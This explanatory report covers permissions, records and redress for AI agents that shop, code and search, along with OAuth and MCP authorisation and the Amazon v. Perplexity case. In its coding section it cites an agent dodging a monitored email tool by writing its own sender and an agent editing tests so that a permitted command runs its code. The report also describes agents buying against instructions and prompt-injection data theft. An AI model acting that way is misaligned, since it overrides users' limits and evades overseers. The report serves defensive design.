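# Permissions, Records and Redress for AI Agents in Search, Coding and Payments

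## What changes when an AI agent acts inside everyday tools?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts or websites. A chatbot uses the same kind of model, but it only returns text, and the reader decides what to do with it. An agent sends the email, edits the file or fills in the checkout form itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, notes that an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot often causes harm only when somebody acts on its output.

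When an AI agent acts inside everyday tools, the model works in a loop. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the model picks a first step, such as searching a mailbox. The software around the model runs that step with a tool, which can be a database query, a web request, a piece of code or a messaging service. The software returns the result to the model as more text, and the model uses it to pick the next step. The loop continues until the model treats the task as finished. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the resulting sequence an execution path. In one of its examples, a customer service agent retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks it against a policy and sends it.

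When an AI agent moves money or deletes files, nobody has written out its steps in advance. It may take different steps on the same request tomorrow, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. Older office software also moves money and deletes files, but a programmer fixed its steps beforehand and an auditor could read them.

The line between an agent and a chatbot with a few extra features is partly subjective, and Staufer and colleagues do not settle on a single definition. To enter their index, a product must meet four conditions. It must do most of a task without continuous input from the user; work towards a broad goal, which in practice means making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions; be able to change things in its surroundings, not just converse; and handle vague requests across a range of tasks. They also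 warn that verbs such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply that the software has intentions.

### Search, code and payments

Google now offers "information agents" in search. A user looking for an apartment, for example, lists every requirement once, and the agent keeps scanning the web in the background and notifies the user when a listing fits. PPC Land's *Google expands search agents to all AI Mode languages for Ultra subscribers* (2026) reports that the agents had reached all of Google's Ultra subscribers by June 12. These agents mostly read, but Google's *A new era for AI Search* also announced a feature that comes closer to acting in the outside world, in which Google phones home repair, beauty or pet care businesses on the user's behalf.

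Coding agents have more room to change things. Anthropic's Claude Code works in a terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer. If a developer asks it to fix a failing test, it reads the relevant files, changes some lines and runs the test. If the test still fails, it reads the error message and tries again.

In payments, an agent can finish a task by making a purchase. Meta introduced a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. According to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), Muse uses a store's ordinary web pages as a customer would, adding items to the cart, filling in the forms and paying. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a more guarded approach, in which a wallet keeps card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase.

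It is hard to say how many people use agents, because the largest published figures count other things. Google reported more than one billion monthly users of AI Mode, its conversational form of search, in May 2026, but that figure mostly counts people asking questions. For coding, the nearest figure covers agents of any kind. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% were at least experimenting with them. Purchases are better measured. Forter, which screens orders for fraud, counts only orders that an agent placed itself, and over the five days to November 30, 2026, it saw 197 times as many on its network of merchants as in the 2025 peak season. That growth started from a very small base. In December 2025, Visa (2025) reported "hundreds" of completed agent transactions and forecast that millions of consumers would buy through agents by the 2026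 holidays. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts agents' share of Black Friday orders at about one in 6,150, or 0.016%. Attitudes are consistent with that low share. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions.

### What each party can see

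Even a small purchase through an agent involves the user and several organisations. The user gives the instruction. The agent provider supplies the agent, and the model developer trained the language model inside it; sometimes these are the same company. An online service, such as a shop or a mail host, receives the agent's requests, and a payment firm moves the money. At work there is also a deployer, the institution that puts the agent to use for its staff, customers or the public. The table gives each party's usual position, though products differ and a contract can widen or narrow it.

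| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction, the agent's replies, the eventual charge or change | The steps in between, unless the provider displays them |
| Deployer | The accounts and access it assigned, and any logs the provider shares | What outside services recorded |
| Agent provider | The instruction, the tools the agent called, the results that came back | What the shop and the payment firm did afterwards |
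| Model developer | The text that went into the model and the text that came out | The state of the user's accounts elsewhere |
| Online service | The account, the requests, the order | The instruction behind the order |
| Payment firm | The payer, the merchant, the amount, the time | The task, and often the item |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that in AI supply chains generally, no single actor fully understands how the whole system works. Users know best what they want the system for, but may know nothing of weaknesses that arose further up the chain. The paper adds the recipient, a party that the table leaves out. A recipient is a person or organisation that experiences the system's action but had no part in producing it, such as someone an agent emails by mistake.

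In recent months, it has become harder for online services to tell when an agent is acting. Some agents buy through a commerce protocol, a set of technical rules under which the store gives the agent a checkout made for it. Others use the pages built for human shoppers. Forter found that this second group placed 15% of agent orders in the week of September 7, 2026 and 80% in the week of November 23. On those pages, an agent can look like any other visitor or like the automated traffic that stores try to block, and Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that merchants notice the agents' visits but cannot tie them to purchases.

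According to Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), existing payment systems assume that a human directly initiates each purchase, so they have no secure way to check whether an agent is genuine or has authority to buy.

### A shirt that nobody ordered

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, uses a hypothetical case to show how these partial views affect a dispute. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway.

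When the user challenges the charge, the retailer produces a record that the order came through the user's account, the agent provider produces the instruction not to buy, and the payment service produces a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task the user set.

An agent can buy something the user told it not to buy, even without hacking or faulty bookkeeping. The user may have approved standing access to the shop weeks earlier. That approval lets the agent present an access token, a piece of data that the shop accepts as proof that an application may act on the account. The token still permits checkout, regardless of what the user asked for today. The instruction "do not buy it" stays in the agent provider's systems, so the shop accepts the token and completes the sale.

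Comparing the records afterwards is of limited help. The retailer may recognise the provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may label the same customer differently. Even an investigator who matches the records and finds the transaction still lacks evidence that the user authorised it.

Kaptein and colleagues explain why an agent could ignore even a plain instruction. Forbidding an action in the text that a model receives makes the action less likely, but nothing in the text blocks it if the model selects it. Wahba reports a test from autumn 2026 in which Visa sent 22 personal agents shopping for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, and many of the failures came from misread preferences. The test is decent evidence that shopping agents misunderstand people, but it did not measure how often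 they buy after being told not to.

Mistakenly buying a $30 shirt costs little, but *An AI agent spent your money* (Stuff, 2026) points out that the same gap between records could affect a $40,000 transfer, an appeal over benefits or a repeat prescription.

### Five questions and four properties

Someone in the user's position needs answers to five questions:

- What did the user permit? The shop's token allowed a purchase and the instruction forbade one.
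- What did the agent do? Each company can describe its own part, and the user needs the whole sequence.
- Can anyone stop it? The user learned of the order from the charge, by which time the moment had passed.
- Can anyone undo it? Perhaps, if the shop accepts returns.
- Who answers for it? The user left the access open, the provider supplied the agent, the developer trained the model and the retailer accepted the token.

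Security researchers arrive at a similar list. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) holds that documentation of an agent is useful only if it helps a competent person or institution decide when to permit, halt, reverse, escalate or contest the agent's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation should be responsible, and finds that current designs make responsibility neither clearly attributable nor enforceable.

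Four properties of a system are relevant to these questions. People often confuse them, and suppliers can easily present a system that has one as though it had the others too.

Permission is the authority that a person or institution has given an agent over particular data and particular actions. If the user had permitted the agent only to browse the shop, the order would have failed at checkout. But a permission describes what an agent may do and doesn't record what it did. Permissions that are sensible individually can also produce a bad result together. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that may read a company database and send email. Each action is allowed, but the agent can use them in sequence to send confidential data outside the company.

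Traceability is the ability to link an outcome, through records of the agent's actions, to an instruction and a responsible party. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that failures of this kind belong to the system as a whole, so only a trace of the full sequence can reconstruct and attribute them. The shirt order is an example, since nobody's record is wrong. If the retailer, the provider and the payment service had all stored a common reference number for the task, the user could prove that the agent went beyond its instructions. But the shirt would still be in the post, and the proof alone would not oblige any of the three to pay.

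Reversibility is the ability to restore the earlier state, or at least to offset what happened. If an agent orders a shirt the user didn't want, a shop with a generous returns policy will refund it without question. The user is then no worse off, but the refund doesn't explain why the agent bought the shirt, and the agent still has the access it needs to order another. Other actions can't be undone even when they are fully documented. If an agent sends someone's medical records to the wrong recipient, a flawless log can show exactly what it sent, but no one can make the recipient forget it.

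Contestability is a person's ability to challenge an action, have it reviewed by someone who can change it, and obtain a remedy. The user in the example can dispute the charge. But the reviewer may find a valid payment and an order from the user's own account, and may reject a justified complaint because another company holds the instruction that would prove it. Better records would help only if the reviewer could access them and had the authority to act on them. A provider could keep a complete record of the order and still send every complaint to a support desk that can't issue refunds.

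## What is an agent allowed to see and do, and who sets the limits?

An agent can reach a mailbox, a code repository or a shop account only if somebody gives it access. The crudest way is to give it the user's password. An application that holds the password can do everything the user can do, and the user can end its access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it. Many online services therefore use OAuth, a standard that gives an application access to part of an account without the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes the current version, still a draft, which would replace the standard of October 2012.

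### From consent to access token

Suppose a user wants an agent to find a flight confirmation in their email. Four parties take part: the user, the agent's application, the mail server that holds the messages, and an authorisation server that issues access tokens. The email provider may run both servers.

1. The application sends the user's browser to the authorisation server with a request for certain scopes, in this case permission to read mail.
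2. The authorisation server checks the user's identity and asks for consent.
3. If the user agrees, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code.
4. The application exchanges the code for an access token. It does this directly with the authorisation server, so the token never passes through the browser.
5. The application presents the token to the mail server along with its request.
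6. The mail server checks the token and, if the scope covers the request, returns the messages.

The application never learns the password. It also can't send or delete mail, because the mail server refuses any request outside the token's scope.

Several parties set that limit. OAuth doesn't define any scopes, so the mail service decides which ones exist. The application chooses which to request, the user accepts or declines, and the authorisation server may grant less than the application requested. The user can only choose from the scopes the service offers, so if a shop has a single scope for using an account, the user can't approve browsing without also approving purchases.

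An access token often works for anyone who holds it, so services make it expire quickly. The authorisation server can also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens without showing the user a consent screen each time one expires. A server may keep extending the refresh token for as long as the application uses it, say, once a week, so a single consent can last indefinitely.

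### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, gives developers one format for connecting an agent to mailboxes, databases and calendars, instead of a separate connector for each. An MCP server sits in front of each tool, and an MCP client sits inside the agent's application. The client fetches a list of the server's tools and passes it to the model. When the model picks one, the client sends the server the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns a result. The project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released the current version on July 28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That figure measures developers' installations, not the number of users.

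The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional for developers. A server that runs on the user's machine normally takes its credentials from that machine's settings, so it can do whatever those credentials allow. For servers on the web, the specification recommends OAuth 2.1 and adds some rules.

Each access token works at only one server. The client names that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from forwarding a token it received. A calendar server that needs the user's mail, for example, must get a separate token from the mail service. Without these rules, anyone who took over the calendar server could try its callers' tokens on their other accounts.

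Under MCP, clients should also follow least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. When a client first makes a request without a token, the server refuses and can list the scopes the request requires. The client asks the user to approve those scopes. If the client later tries something its token doesn't cover, such as writing to a file it could only read, the server refuses again and names the missing scope, and the client requests a new token that includes it.

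The procedure works against its own principle in two places. First, the client should request its old scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose any, but it has no step for giving a scope back, so its access tends to grow. Second, if a server's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Under the specification, servers are supposed to advertise a minimal set, but security guidance from the Model Context Protocol project lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. A client that connects to such a server will ask the user for all of them. According to the same guidance, someone who steals a broad token can reach unrelated tools at once, and cancelling the token interrupts every job that depends on it.

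At work, the employer may give consent instead of the user. An extension that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has declared stable lets an organisation grant access to MCP servers centrally, so the servers are already connected when employees first log in. The employer then sets the limits, which employees may never see.

### Why an old approval still permits today's purchase

OAuth worked as designed when the shop in the shirt case accepted a token from weeks earlier. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorisation server evaluates its policies only when it creates a token, and that the shop then needs only to check the token. This means the shop doesn't have to consult a central policy server on every request. This design suits a budgeting app that reads the same bank account every night. But an agent may get a different task every hour while its token stays the same.

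Short expiry times protect against token theft, so they don't help here. When an access token expires, the application uses its refresh token to get a new one with the same scope, and the user notices nothing. OAuth also lets the application request a narrower scope, so an agent provider could ask for a browse-only token for today's search if the shop offers that scope. But the provider would still decide whether to restrict its own agent.

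*AI Identity* (2026) traces the difficulty to OAuth's assumptions that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one application to one service. Neither assumption holds for an agent that works overnight and shares the job with other agents.

In Fortune, Luitel proposes sending the limits of a task with the agent's request. The agent provider would turn the user's instruction into a short set of rules: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and give no other agent the power to buy. The user would approve the rules and the provider would sign them. At checkout, the retailer would refuse any order that breaks them, even though the token gives access to the whole account. This would have stopped the shirt order, but it requires retailers and providers to agree on a format, and someone has to notice if the software misinterprets the instruction.

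### Borrowed rights or a separate identity

Many agents act as their users. An agent that takes over a browser in which the user is logged in to a website inherits every right of that account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. It recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that received it. The service can then grant the agent fewer rights than it grants the user.

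*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of inherited rights causing harm without any attack. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it writes a diagnosis without the video. It adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information, but the physician overlooks the caveat. If the login had described the agent and its limitations, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

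An agent that borrows the user's login works immediately, but giving it a separate identity means somebody has to register it, choose its limits and adjust them when a legitimate task fails. A separate identity also does not restrict the agent by itself. An agent with its own name and a permanent key to the whole customer database is easier to recognise than one using a person's login, but it is hardly safer.

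South and colleagues propose using existing login systems to identify agents and set their limits. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as the one behind a "sign in with" button, and registers the agent there. An ID token identifies the user, as it does in logins today. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. The user also signs a new kind of token, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when that authority expires. An online service that trusts the identity provider can check all three tokens before it lets the agent in.

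Writing the limits down is the harder part. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which covers the jobs an agent may do, from resource scoping, which covers the files, tools and data it may use. People naturally describe tasks in ordinary words, but a phrase such as "private emails" is too vague for a computer to enforce reliably. An operating system can easily enforce a rule that a folder is read-only. South and colleagues therefore propose backing task descriptions with resource rules written by a language model. For example, a user might ask to give an agent access to everything about "projectAlpha" except the financial folders. The model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user corrects and approves.

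Much depends on that final check, because a model that overlooks a budget file with an odd name will produce a list that looks right, and the user can spot the omission only by knowing about the file. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to later research. Resource rules also do little to help the shirt buyer, who wanted the agent to use the shop but not to buy, unless the shop treats checkout as a separate resource.

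### Passing authority from agent to agent

Agents also hand work to other agents. An assistant that plans a trip might pass the calendar work to a scheduling agent, which might ask a third agent to look for clashes. Researchers want authority to narrow at each of these handoffs and call the narrowing attenuation. Let A₀ be the user's authority, Aᵢ the authority of the i-th agent in the chain and Tᵢ the limits of the task it receives. Then

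Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Tᵢ

and it follows that Aᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ₋₁ and Aᵢ ⊆ Tᵢ. An agent may do something only if the party above it may do it and the task includes it. Three handoffs might go as follows.

| Handoff | Delegator's authority | Limits of the task | Authority passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | Read mail, send mail, read calendar, edit calendar, pay | Read mail, read calendar, edit calendar | Read mail, read calendar, edit calendar |
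| Assistant to scheduling agent | Read mail, read calendar, edit calendar | Read calendar, edit calendar, send mail | Read calendar, edit calendar |
| Scheduling agent to clash checker | Read calendar, edit calendar | Read calendar, read mail | Read calendar |

The scheduling agent's task includes mailing invitations, but the assistant can't send mail, so it can't pass on that right. The clash checker's task includes reading mail. The user and the assistant may read mail, but the scheduling agent, which sits between them and the clash checker, may not, so it can't pass on that right either. An attacker who takes over the clash checker can therefore only look at the calendar, but the invitations will stay unsent until someone with the right to send mail steps in.

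*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) extends the rule to prohibitions. Each time one agent hands work to another, the receiving agent can use only the resources, actions and classes of data permitted to both, and it is bound by both agents' lists of forbidden combinations. No agent later in the chain can therefore remove a ban that the user imposed.

Limits that agents use up, such as spending limits, need separate treatment. Suppose the user allows $100 of spending and the assistant has already spent $60. If the assistant gives another agent a limit of $100, that limit is no greater than its own, but total spending could reach $160. Muruaga therefore makes each agent inherit the amount already used. The proof that potential damage never grows along the chain depends on this running total.

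OAuth doesn't fit the rule well. *AIP* (2026) points out that an agent holding an OAuth token can't narrow it and has to ask the authorisation server for one with fewer permissions. *AIP* also says that this exchange loses the record of earlier parties, but according to Muruaga, the new token can contain a nested list of them. Even with that list, the token can give the last agent in the chain as much authority as the first.

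Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder narrow the authority a token carries. The holder adds a restriction, such as an expiry time or a single permitted recipient, and seals it with a calculation that later holders can't reverse, so they can add restrictions but can't remove earlier ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the service receiving the token can't apply restrictions it doesn't understand. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each delegating agent signs its own link in the chain of tokens. A verifier checks the chain from the last token to the first and rejects all of it if any signature fails, any link widens the authority or anyone has withdrawn a grant.

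Designers agree more on the principle that permissions should narrow as they are delegated (attenuation) than on how to enforce it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would also forbid any link in a delegation chain from passing on more than its delegator held. *InterSAGE* (2026), a rival design, criticises OAuth-based schemes, including South and colleagues', for not maintaining attenuation through chains of several stages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls attenuation an intuition shared by a few early papers and warns against treating it as a consensus.

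### When two permitted actions make a forbidden one

Attenuation limits what each agent may do, but it doesn't by itself restrict the order of the agent's actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read the user's mailbox and post to the web, but not to post after reading the mail, in case it leaks something private. An ordinary list of permissions can allow both actions but can't include a rule about their order.

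Kaptein and colleagues express such bans as policies on the execution path. A policy is a function π(A, P, s*, Σ), where A is the agent, P is the path so far, s* is the action the agent proposes next and Σ is a record that the organisation shares across all its agents. The function returns a number from 0, for no violation, to 1, for a certain one. The mailbox rule is then

π = 1 if s* is a web post and P contains a mailbox read; otherwise π = 0.

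Suppose the agent posts a question on a travel forum, reads the mailbox and then tries to post a follow-up. The policy checks each action against the path, meaning the agent's earlier actions. It returns 0 for the first post and the mailbox read, so both go through. It returns 1 for the second post because the path now contains a mailbox read, and the software blocks the post. An ordinary permission list would either allow both posts or block both, because its rules depend only on the agent and the type of action.

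The software can check a single flag that records whether the agent has read the mailbox, rather than search the whole history each time. The software needs to run outside the agent and check each action before the agent carries it out, because checking the logs afterwards can reveal a leak but not prevent it.

Muruaga's basic design forbids pairs of actions in either order, so an agent that had posted to the forum couldn't read the mailbox afterwards, which is stricter than this user needs. An extension to ordered sequences can allow this order and forbid only the reverse.

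Even the ordered rule has gaps. The agent could read the mail and give a summary to a second agent, which has read nothing and may post freely. The shared record Σ is meant to catch this. An agent that keeps notes could also read the mail today and post tomorrow, and Muruaga's guarantees assume that attackers can't work across sessions. Opening a web page is another gap, because the agent sends out the page's address, which can contain text from a private message. If the rule counts opening a page as reading, the agent could leak the mail without posting.

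Recent changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) affect where this history can be stored. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, so each request is now sent independently. The tool's name is in a header, so a gateway between the agent and its tools can approve or refuse the call without reading the rest of the message. This makes single actions easier to check, but to check a sequence, the gateway or the agent's application has to keep its own record of earlier requests.

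Some policies need a score rather than a yes or no. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, the score for sending data outside rises with the sensitivity of what the agent has already read. Data at sensitivity level 2 of 4 gives a score of 0.5. If a second policy returns 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, and the organisation decides what score should stop the agent. This formula assumes the two policies are independent, and a sensitivity level divided by 4 is only loosely a probability. Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework without experiments, and they list calibrating such scores as an open problem.

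### Prompt injection as a permission problem

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one body of text, and can mistake the material for part of the request. Anyone who can email the user can therefore attempt prompt injection against an agent that reads the mailbox.

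Developers can train a model to ignore such text, but Muruaga argues that the damage depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do. If an email tells an agent to forward the user's invoices to a stranger, an agent that can't send anything can't comply, even if the email deceives it. Limiting permissions can therefore prevent harm even when nothing recognises the attack.

Muruaga's design combines attenuation, forbidden combinations and a check of each action against the task the user declared. To test the defence separately from the model, Muruaga assumed the attack had already fooled the model and inserted the attacker's tool call into each run after the agent's first legitimate call. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted attacks, data theft succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the defence and never with it. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the defence blocked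 all 544 attempts to steal data. Because the test inserted the malicious calls itself, the 75% to 100% figure does not estimate how often injected text fools a current model.

The defence did less well against other kinds of harm. Comparing actions with the declared task cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Some attacks use the same kind of action that the task requires, so a check on types of action can miss them. Muruaga also leaves the detailed inputs of each tool call to other safeguards, so this defence might well miss an injected instruction that changes the account number on a bill the agent is supposed to pay.

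The checks take under a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases on an idle machine, but the agent completes fewer tasks with them in place. Across 949 pairings of a task with an attack in AgentDojo, its success rate was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in the other. A hospital might accept that, while someone who wants help with restaurant bookings might switch the defence off. The results come from benchmark tests run by the system's designer, although the code and data are public.

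### Code, mail and personal files

Much of what a coding agent does doesn't go through OAuth. The agent runs commands on the developer's computer. Unless something restricts them, those commands have the same permissions as the developer, so they can read the developer's private keys as well as the project's files.

An allowlist names the commands, folders or websites that the agent may use, and the software refuses everything else or asks for approval. Allowlists of commands are easy to read but restrict less than they appear to. If a developer lets a coding agent run the project's tests without asking, the agent can edit the tests, and the permitted command will then run whatever code the agent has put in them. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar workaround, in which an agent avoids the email tool that its employer monitors by writing its own function for sending email.

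A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the operating system blocks access to files and networks outside it. The restriction applies to every program inside, including any that the agent writes. But if the agent has to download software packages, the sandbox must allow some network traffic, and the agent can try to send data out by the same route.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers on a user's own machine need similar limits. The MCP project's security guidance warns of a start-up command that installs a package and also uploads the user's private key. An application that offers one-click installation must show the user the whole command and wait for approval. It should also run the server in a sandbox with minimal rights and let the user grant access to particular folders or network connections. Since the sandbox is only recommended, a product can meet the requirements and still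 run the server with all of the user's rights.

An AI search agent may ask only for permission to read a person's mail and files, but even read-only access exposes it to injected text and gives it private material that could leak. Permission to read mail also typically covers the whole mailbox, even if the question concerns a single flight. Until services offer narrower permissions, the safest search agent is probably one that cannot send anything out, including by opening web addresses it chooses.

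*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Permission to read settles only the first. A search agent could read a few appointment reminders and infer an illness that the user has never mentioned to anyone, and the mail server cannot prevent this. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service can, for example, refuse to let an assistant use work documents to fill in a personal form. This separation fails if the agent keeps one memory for both.

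## Can a website or platform refuse a user's agent?

A user can give an agent access to an account, but the account is held on computers run by a shop, bank or social network. That platform sets the conditions for using its computers, and those conditions may prohibit an agent that the user has authorized.

In the United States, a platform can currently refuse a user's agent by banning agents in its terms of service and blocking them with software. But in the leading case, Amazon v. Perplexity, Amazon has so far failed to use computer hacking laws to keep an agent out. A Senate bill would require the largest platforms to admit agents that meet certain conditions.

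### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that works like Google Chrome but has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon at the user's request. According to *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that its AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards.

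The companies' main dispute was over the user-agent string, a line of text with which a browser identifies itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal the Assistant. Amazon still detected and blocked the Assistant at one point, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string.

On October 31, 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter (Amazon, 2025). Amazon complained that Perplexity's terms let Perplexity collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. It also complained that Perplexity's agent made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

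Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of secretly accessing customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity had already said Amazon was using its dominance to stifle competition.

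To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information as a result and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate commerce.

A user's permission doesn't necessarily authorise an agent to access a platform. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 precedent, Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit let a platform withdraw a third party's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026, the district court took a similar view of Perplexity's agent, Comet, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. It issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the agent from Amazon's store until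 the case was decided. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) calls that decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction within days (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and cancelled it on August 4.

### Which computer enters the store

The appeals court's reasoning depends on how a request travels. When a user sends the Assistant shopping, four things happen:

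1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for the next step.
4. The Assistant follows them in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Under Supreme Court precedent, accessing a computer means entering it. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does that, which the judges read as a person or a company. They treated the Assistant as a tool and concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with its help, and that Perplexity had not entered them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

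Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously, unlike a browser that fills in an address, and that its actions are those of the company whose servers direct it. The judges accepted that no earlier case fitted well. In Power Ventures, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and considered only whether it had permission. But the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could also have made users guilty of helping Perplexity to trespass, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with a browser. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which describes a brief that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union submitted to the court, adds the concern that Amazon's reading would discourage journalists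 and researchers.

The ruling covers only access under these two hacking laws, on the evidence then before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as for negligence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that an agent with more autonomy, or one that communicates more directly with a website's servers, could still break the law. For example, some agents work in a browser on the provider's own servers, so those servers, rather than the user's computer, would contact Amazon. A user might give both kinds of agent the same permission and never notice which computer was doing the browsing.

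Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court let its ruling stand on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

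The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, the hacking claim might also revive, because the judges expressly left room for a different result on different facts. No court has yet given a final ruling on either claim.

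### Refusal by contract

The appeals court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon did so on September 20, when it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon told users who sent Muse to its store that access by an unauthorised agent violated its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". This wording puts the customer in breach, even though Meta built the agent and decided how it would browse.

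Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which Amazon believes should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Amazon also said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, and collected account data.

Meta had already said at Muse's launch that the agent has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. That answers part of the complaint, since an attacker who tricks the model can't make it reveal a password it has never seen. But a break-in at Meta's storage could still expose the credentials kept there.

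Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. An agent that goes straight to one product may skip the sponsored listings, and eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describes advertising revenue as one of the things Amazon is protecting. Amazon told reporters that agents also bypass its personalised recommendations. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying.

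According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*, Amazon has its own experimental agent, "Buy for Me", which completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app, and the company has signalled openness to outside agents in future. For now, though, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Other retailers admit agents through the commerce protocols described earlier.

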